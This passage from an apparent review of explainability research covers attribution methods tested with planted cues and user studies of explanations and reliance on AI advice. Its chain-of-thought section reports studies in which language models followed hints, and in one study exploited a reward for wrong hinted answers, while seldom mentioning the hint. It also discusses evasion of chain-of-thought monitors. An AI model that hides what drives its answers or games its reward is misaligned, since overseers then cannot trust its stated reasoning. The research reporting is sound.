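| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

No method performed well on every type of data. The plain gradient was nearly perfect on a table with three features but poor on images. RISE, which hides random parts of the input and measures how the output changes, was the best on time series. Scores on images varied so much from one picture to the next that the differences between methods mean little. On a second measure, which checks whether the highlighted pixels are the important ones, LIME scored 0.93 on images, far ahead of the other methods. A random map would score 0.5. LIME separates the bird from the background well but does not show which part of the bird mattered.

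KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored 0.01. This may understate how well it can perform, because the researchers gave it a very small set of background data to save computation and treated each moment in the series as a separate feature.

Like activation patching, the known answers can miss causes that substitute for each other. If a model can recognize a bird from either its beak or its wings, removing only one doesn't change the model's output, so both get a score of zero. A method that correctly credited both would lose points.

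### Planted cues

The best-known argument for heatmaps is a case where they revealed that an image classifier was using a copyright watermark to recognize horses, a shortcut nobody had been looking for. To test whether explanations reliably reveal shortcuts, researchers plant known ones.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to those of all the pre-pubescent children. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To verify that each model used its cue, they added the cue to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every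 cue.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when a flawed model processed a tagged image, but they often highlighted it for normal models too. On a task with dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps matched the tag's location slightly better for a model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71). None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background. For images without the cue, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. An engineer who didn't know what to look for would have only these images.

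TCAV, which tests for concepts that the user names, raised fewer false alarms and could detect the tag and the stripes.

The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and asked them whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

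| Participants saw | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, normal model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants conclusively rejected the flawed models only when they had been warned and were using TCAV. This is fair but a little severe, because participants without a warning who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have prompted some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a defective model.

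*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimism about post-hoc explanations, arguing that some may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that explanations contain the relevant information, but only a study with people can show whether a person would notice it.

The most damaging result for the watermark story comes from *Feature salience* (2026), in which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained on the first version clearly learned the shortcut, because their score on a standard measure of accuracy (where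 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was no longer informative. Those trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more for networks trained on informative watermarks than for those trained on uninformative ones. But with all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance in both groups. Whether a test image had a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, while the kind of watermark the network had learned from explained 2 or 3 per cent. That small difference was statistically solid, but too small for a single heatmap to reveal much about a single network.

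Clark and colleagues think the methods mainly respond to whatever is bright or sharp-edged in the picture. To check, they reversed how the computer stores brightness, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The images and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but for two of the methods, watermarks now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it.

Part of the evidence can be interpreted differently. The heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance for networks that had never seen one in training. This may not be an error, because those networks also did worse on watermarked test images, scoring 0.87 when the test set had uninformative watermarks and 0.90 when it had none. The watermark was therefore affecting their output, and a faithful heatmap might well have marked it. Similarly, a network trained on uninformative watermarks may need those pixels to subtract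 the watermark from the animal behind it. Under the second meaning of ground truth, then, not all of this importance is mistaken. It is still hard to justify treating a network that used the watermark as evidence about dogs almost identically to one that didn't.

The network in the horse example may still have relied on the copyright mark. Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings as the original study, and their results suggest that the heatmap would probably have highlighted the mark whether or not the network relied on it. An engineer who sees such a heatmap should check it by removing the mark and running the model again.

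Another encouraging result comes from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which put a small patch on a growing fraction of the dog pictures in a training set, then added the same patch to pictures of ships. As the fraction rose, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and the explanations concentrated more on the patch. The patch on the test ships stayed the same throughout, so its brightness cannot account for the trend. The method's developers ran the test themselves and used one simple dataset, but varying how strongly the network relies on a cue is a better design than comparing the cue's presence with its absence.

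### Hints and chains of thought

Researchers can test a language model's chain of thought in much the same way, using a hint instead of the watermark. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the answer would mention the hint.

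Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 per cent across 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported the answer favoured by the cue, and only one acknowledged the cue. The rest gave reasons unrelated to the order of the options, and many were persuasive.

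In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, from a user's opinion to an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the chain of thought 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Further training on tasks with checkable answers raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off below 30 per cent.

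Chen and colleagues correct the percentages for chance, because models sometimes change their answers without a hint. Suppose 100 answers change to the hinted option, 20 of them would have changed to it anyway, and the hint appears in 20 of the texts. The raw rate is 20 per cent, but the hint influenced only 80 of the answers, so the corrected rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent.

In a second experiment, closer to the behaviour that developers worry about, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring system rewarded that answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates from 2023 and 2025 are weak evidence about the chains of thought of current systems.

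People disagree about what it shows when a hint changes a model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. One view is that the text is unfaithful because it gives reasons other than the one that changed the answer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. When METR made the hints so complicated that the model had to work out what they implied, that reasoning almost always appeared in the chain of thought. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar argument the same year in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish text that rationalizes an answer from text that carries out a computation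 the model could not do without it.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Elaborate misbehaviour takes planning, so someone who monitors a model for it has some reason to find the chain of thought useful. But if a language model marked down the refused loan applicant for her postcode, it would need no reasoning to do so. The chain of thought can omit one-step influences like this, so it may not include the reason for her refusal even if it is informative about hard problems.

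Both sides of this dispute face two limits of the hint test. A text can mention a hint but misstate its role, and the test covers only influences that a researcher thought to add. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), instead cut the text short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the text to reach it, while a changed answer shows that the text was part of the cause, although it may omit other causes. Moshkovitz and colleagues say this work makes claims of faithfulness testable, but add that it is not evidence that chains of thought are faithful in general.

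People can also manipulate explanations, and some kinds of training make a chain of thought less useful for monitoring. A good test result therefore applies only to the system and conditions tested.

### Explanations that could turn out wrong

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. Moshkovitz and colleagues want every paper on explainability to meet this standard. In their checklist, they ask authors whether any experiment could refute the paper's main claim, and they cite the randomization tests as a good example. They warn authors there against treating a claim as an axiom and giving no evidence for it.

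To survey current practice, the researchers had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 11 per cent as formally defining what the explanations were supposed to achieve, and 56 per cent as claiming to evaluate faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness can measure very different things, however, as the opposite results for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation show. The figures are also approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a sample of only 25 answers.

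Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee for most feature scores, but a standard test could still measure how often a method is right about trained networks of a given kind. The planted-cue experiments suggest that such a test most needs pairs of models, one that uses a cue and one that ignores it. Suppose a heatmap method highlights the hospital tag in 90 per cent of images when the model uses the tag and in 85 per cent when the model ignores it. If half of all models use the tag, seeing it highlighted raises the probability that this model uses it from 50 per cent to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51 per cent. A benchmark that includes only models that use the cue would not reveal this problem.

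Both models in a pair should process identical images, so that brightness and sharp edges cannot favour either one. The researchers would have to confirm by intervention whether each model uses the cue, and fix the explanation method's settings before seeing any answers. An edge detector and an untrained network should take the same test, to show what score a method can get without explaining anything. For chains of thought, the equivalent test would use hints ranging from those a model can simply copy to those it has to work out, and would report how often the model mentions the hints at each level of difficulty. If the test reported only a single average over easy hints, or over hard ones, the choice of hints would decide the dispute.

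The people reading the explanations must also not know what the cue is. Adebayo and colleagues' participants did best when they had a warning and a method that let them test for a named concept, but an engineer examining a real model has no warning and doesn't know which concept to test for. One group could plant the cues, and another, knowing only that there might be some, could use the explanations to look for them. The test should involve people who have to decide whether to use the model, and would measure how often they find planted cues with each method and how often they report cues that aren't there.

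## Controlled experiments on explanations and reliance

People who look for planted cues judge a model once, before it goes into use, but a loan officer who works with a bank's model has to judge each recommendation, because some are right and others are wrong. If explanations calibrate trust, they should help her tell which are which. To test this, researchers give people a series of decisions with known answers and the same AI advice, but show explanations to only some participants. The conclusions they can draw depend on which outcomes they measure.

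### Measuring appropriate reliance

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, but the answers predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show that trust was calibrated, since some of the advice people follow may be wrong.

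Benk and Sokol note that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often users agree with the AI. This works better if they count agreement with right and wrong advice separately, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that agreement can be a coincidence. If the officer already considers an application sound and the model recommends approval, she will approve it whether or not she pays attention to the model.

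They therefore ask people to answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. They ignore cases where the first answer already matched the advice, and calculate two rates from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person kept the right answer, out of all cases in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

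Underreliance is 100 per cent minus the first rate, and overreliance is 100 per cent minus the second. Suppose loan officers disagree with the model in 30 cases, and the model is right in 20. The table compares what they do with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
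| Right in the end | 19 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

With explanations, the officers get two more cases right, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would adopt the explanations. But overreliance also rises, with the officers following 50 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 30 per cent. They follow 80 per cent of the right advice, up from 60 per cent. The gap is 30 points both times, so the officers are no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

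The officers have only become more willing to follow the model, which helped because it was right twice as often as it was wrong. If it had been right in only 10 of the 30 cases, the same rates of following its advice would have given 6 + 14 = 20 right answers without explanations and 8 + 10 = 18 with them. An explanation that helped the officers judge the advice would widen the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

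Researchers also use other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews them and finds limited research on whether they are valid across domains. Terminology is also inconsistent. When a person abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, some researchers call this "correct AI reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance".

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) object to judging reliance by a decision's outcome. Suppose a model recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, an officer who approved both relied on the model appropriately for the borrower who repaid and inappropriately for the one who defaulted. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people defer to the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are. This is a fairer way to judge one officer. In a large experiment,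 however, luck affects people with and without explanations about equally, so outcome-based rates still allow a fair comparison between the groups.

### Visible models and highlighted words

An explanation may fail to help because it is unfaithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled out this possibility by showing people the model itself. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either all of its coefficients or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

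The first experiment had 1,250 participants, split about evenly among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood how it worked. Yet they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although the model was more accurate than the participants. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't.

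The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States, and gave much the same results. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartments were unusual, and seeing the coefficients then did them almost no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the extra bathrooms because the numbers had overloaded them. Participants in the first experiment also had little reason to look closely, since they received $2.50 however good their estimates were.

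Many earlier experiments seemed more encouraging, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was far more accurate than the participants. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with help from an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores.

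Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a written argument for a logic question.

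On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But explanations did not improve performance significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues gave a more favourable result. They analysed data from 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine and earned 12 cents for each right answer. About half of them saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

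| | Advice only (%) | Advice with highlights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9 | 56.3 |

People without highlights followed 28 per cent of the wrong advice and 30 per cent of the right advice, so they were probably just reluctant to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 per cent as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. With highlights, the gap between the two rates grew from about 1.5 points to about 8, as it should if the explanations are useful. The advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points for people with highlights and lowered it by 1.6 points for the others, a statistically significant difference. Following the AI more often would not have been enough to raise accuracy, because the AI was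 right only half of the time.

This is evidence for explanations, but it is fragile. The increase in switching only just reached significance, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The second rate is so uncertain that highlights could have lowered it by ten points. Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

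### Thinking first and checking cheaply

If people accept explanations without thinking about them, designers can try to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, such as making users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's advice. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply presenting explanations.

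They also involved a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the one that produced more errors. People with a high Need for Cognition, a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited more than others.

The third apartment experiment offers some support for the same conclusion. Participants estimated each price before and after seeing the model. Those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than those in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already examined the apartment themselves. This evidence is weaker than a comparison between randomly assigned groups because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

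Researchers can calculate the two rates only if participants answer alone first, and these results suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance. The people in the hotel review experiment may therefore have been more careful than users who see the AI's answer straight away.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 20 cents, checking raises average earnings by at most 4 cents per answer. For that gain, people may reasonably skip a check that takes a minute, but not one that takes five seconds.

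In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions. Checking a highlighted path through a difficult maze is easy and takes much less time than finding the way without it.

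### Later experiments

Later research has mostly confirmed that explanations make people more willing to follow advice but not much better at judging it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates. Compared with explanations based on features alone, explanations that included examples made people between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent more likely to switch to correct advice. But compared with no explanation, they made people between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent less likely to keep a correct answer. The ranges are wide, but both effects are in the same direction as in the loan officers' example.

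Most of these experiments let people only accept or reject the advice. In practice, people may move part of the way towards it. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) measured how far. The researchers asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and a system's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. People deviated from the inaccurate scores, but those who received explanations deviated less. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. The researchers collected the data in 2022.

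*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations also did not have a significantly different effect on whether people followed right or wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart, even though appropriate reliance improved overall.

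Another approach is to warn people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated 15 assessments of skin lesions, which included a melanoma score, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a heatmap. Five groups received different introductions. One group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of uncertain predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

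Whether the examples were confident or uncertain made no difference. The clearest contrast was between people who got the warning about altered photographs and people who saw no examples. The gap between trust in individual predictions and the model's performance differed significantly between these two groups on three of six performance measures. Ventura and colleagues consider their hypothesis about limitations partly confirmed but describe the differences as inconsistent. They found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

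The researchers attach more importance to the set of cases that people happened to see. That set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's performance, compared with about 3 per cent for the introduction. The researchers infer that participants noticed how well the model was doing.

Much of this difference could be an artefact of the calculation. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, and the model was right 70 per cent of the time in one set and 50 per cent in another, the distances between trust and accuracy would be 0 and 20. The set would then explain all of the variation in distance, even though trust was the same in both sets. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

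The study also does not show what the heatmap contributed, because every group had one. It measured ratings instead of decisions. Participants separately rated their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, but the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so most people seem to have given nearly the same answer to all three questions.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied AI confidence scores, which Bansal and colleagues had found to be about as useful as explanations. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. When the AI showed high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the confidence scores were reversed, the gain was only 2 points. Accurate confidence scores can help people calibrate their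 reliance, but people also follow misleading ones.

### The white-box paradox

Explanations can persuade people that wrong advice is reliable. This is called the white-box paradox, because opening up a black box should expose its mistakes. When this happens, people give up their own right answers at a higher rate. Fregosi and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which an incoherent or irrelevant explanation makes people reject right advice. They call this a halo effect, which is confusing because psychologists normally use that term when a good impression in one respect improves judgements in others.

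The paradox arises partly because most methods explain only the model's answer, so when that answer is wrong, the explanation presents the evidence for it anyway. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may faithfully show what influenced the model, but someone who reads only those words will probably agree with the model.

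Showing evidence for both possible answers can reduce overreliance. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, with 50 people in each of three groups, highlights for both answers caused less overreliance than highlights for the AI's answer alone. In their main study, they explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure. There were some signs of better reliance, but no significant improvement in accuracy over the other explanations.

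In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients missed more of its errors, even though they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. The coefficients seem to have distracted people more than persuaded them. Distraction needs a different remedy, since showing a second set of evidence to someone who already has too much to read could make the problem worse.

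### Competing accounts

One account of these results is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever reasons it gives. If so, explanations should increase how often people follow right advice and wrong advice by about the same amount, as they did in the loan officers' example. The results of Bansal and colleagues broadly fit this prediction, and so does the finding in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the effect did not differ between correct and incorrect advice.

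*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes that overreliance can result from an illusion of explanatory depth, in which users think they understand a system better than they do. In its experiments, explanations by analogy and conversational interfaces sometimes seemed to create this illusion.

The competence account does not easily explain the results of the apartment experiments, in which people did not follow the model more when it was fully visible. It also doesn't explain why highlights changed people's decisions about hotel reviews but not their reported trust, or why explanations reduced overreliance in some of the mazes.

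The maze experiments are the best evidence for the effort account. If people ignore explanations because checking them is too much work, overreliance should fall when checking becomes easier or more profitable, and it did. The success of thinking-first designs is also consistent with this account. But ignoring explanations can't be the whole story, because explanations often made wrong advice more persuasive, and an explanation that everyone ignored would have no effect. The two accounts are compatible if people notice that there is an explanation, take it as a good sign, and don't check it.

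Fok and Weld argue that even careful readers can't use most explanations. They think an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the maze to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A path to the exit proves that the exit is reachable, but if a path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out.

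One review sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to achieve it without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They counted written arguments as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law school questions, and someone who had not seen the results might have classified them differently. They also counted only complementary performance as success. An explanation can fall short of that standard and still help people compared with AI-only support, as the highlights on the hotel reviews may have done. Those highlights could not prove that a review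 was fake, so their apparent benefit counts against a strict version of the account, though Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification.

The account fits the failures well. A regression coefficient shows how a model uses the number of bathrooms, but not whether the predicted price is right. The account also explains why thinking harder is not always enough, since a careful reader who can't check an explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch.

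Fok and Weld's argument makes faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, which is awkward for research on causal explanations. A valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out even if the AI guessed the answer and drew the path afterwards. A faithful list of a model's weights, however, may be impossible for a person to check against the case. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations have other uses, such as debugging, audits and learning over time what an AI is good at. An explanation that merely supported the decision would not be enough for a refused loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model actually did.

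### Designing explanations for verification

In practice, this means designing explanations around what a user can check. For a factual question, the explanation might be the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer. For other tasks, it may have to cover the alternatives. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing the shortest path to the exit the AI chose would hardly help, because another exit might be nearer. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let people compare them.

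For some decisions, no explanation can let a person verify the model's recommendation. Whether a borrower will repay, for example, depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. A loan officer can still check some of the information behind the recommendation, such as whether the income on the form matches the applicant's payslips. An explanation could highlight the entries that most affected the score and include the supporting documents. It could also flag applications of a kind the model often gets wrong, so that she knows when to consider overriding it.

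A good test of the verification account would measure how checkable the explanations are before anyone uses them to make decisions, instead of classifying them afterward. One group could see answers with their explanations and judge only whether each answer was right, while researchers recorded accuracy and time. Other groups would then make decisions using explanations that varied independently in how easy they were to check and whether they were faithful. If Fok and Weld are right, ease of checking should widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, and faithfulness should matter little.

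The comparison group should see the AI's answer and a well-calibrated confidence score, since adding explanations has often failed to improve on these. The cases should include wrong answers with convincing explanations and right answers with poor ones. Some participants should also see the advice immediately, without answering alone first. Researchers could not calculate the two rates for these participants, but could compare how often their final answers matched wrong advice. This would show whether explanations still help people who haven't been made to think first.

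## User experiments with causal and counterfactual explanations

If Fok and Weld are right, it should matter little to a single decision whether an explanation is faithful. Much of the research on causal explanations rests on the opposite hope, that people judge a system better when they know what really produced its output. Experiments with users have tested parts of this idea, but "causal" can refer to three different properties of an explanation:

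- **Wording.** "The bank refused you because you earn 40,000 euros" and "If you had earned 54,000 euros, the bank would have approved you" can describe the same model. Psychologists usually call the "because" version causal and the "if" version counterfactual.
- **Truth about the model.** This is faithfulness: the entries that the explanation names must affect the model's output in the way it describes.
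- **Truth about the world.** Here the change has to work in the applicant's life, where a raise would also affect her savings.

### "Because" and "if"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual and causal explanations. They asked 127 people to predict the output of a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features, such as body weight and units drunk. Participants first predicted the result for 40 cases and saw the app's result after each answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation (if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5, he would have been under the limit), and another read a causal one (John was over the limit because he drank 5 units). A control group saw only the result. Everyone then predicted the results for 40 new cases without feedback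 or explanations.

| | Counterfactual | "Because" | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (%) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Satisfaction (summed ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (summed ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted the app significantly better than the control group, by about four cases in 80. The "because" group did not differ significantly from either other group. But people trusted the app much more with counterfactuals than with "because" statements, and were more satisfied. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation people prefer could make them feel better about a system without teaching them much about it.

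The two explanations also differed in content. "3 units instead of 5" shows roughly where the limit lies for John, while "because he drank 5 units" repeats a number already on the screen. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, removed this difference by using phrases like "fewer units" and "many units". In their first experiment, 177 participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted the app's output for 16 new cases. Some used the alcohol app, and others used a chemical safety app with the same logic but unfamiliar technical terms. People again found counterfactuals more helpful, but predicted equally well with either wording. Familiarity mattered more, with 66 per cent of predictions correct for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50.

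In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals led to significantly better decisions overall, but they were clearly more helpful in only eight of the 16 cases, and "because" statements were more helpful in six. Counterfactuals helped more when the actual outcome was good, while "because" statements helped more when it was bad. In both situations, the more helpful explanation mentioned the bad outcome, such as being over the limit. The benefit may therefore come from mentioning the danger rather than from the use of "if" or "because".

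Other researchers have sometimes overstated such results. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) summarizes earlier studies as showing that counterfactual explanations are more effective than mechanistic ones at helping users predict a system. In these two studies, any such advantage over "because" explanations was too small to detect. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for human participants, compares the models with a fixed human ranking of counterfactual first, causal second and control last. Warren and colleagues did find a significant trend in that order, but the causal group did not differ reliably from either of the others, so the ranking is a weak standard for judging a substitute. Counterfactual explanations can also improve comprehension without reliably raising trust, as in a study by Wang and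 Yin cited in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025).

### Mistaking the model for the world

An explanation can accurately describe a model and still mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some, such as education, plausibly affect salary. Others are more likely to result from it, such as renting a penthouse, or to be unrelated to it, such as owning an office plant.

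A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. On a scale from 0 to 100, all participants rated how strongly they expected people with an office plant to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom get one.

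People who read the counterfactuals recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups did, but they did not consider the factors significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. The counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary but not about what correlates with it. Recommendations about education and about working in the public or private sector were already high and did not change significantly. The increase came from the other factors, most of which few people would expect to raise a salary.

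The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. Recommending something is also an imperfect measure of believing that it works, since a participant might suggest an office plant just in case, knowing it can do little harm. But the effect appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people, half of whom also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes. With the note, people who read counterfactuals made no stronger recommendations than people who had seen only the prediction.

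A warning can help and is easy to add, but it doesn't tell people which factors are causes, and recommendations seem to have decreased for nearly all of the factors. Someone refused a loan needs to know that earning more would help and that copying some habit of wealthy customers would not.

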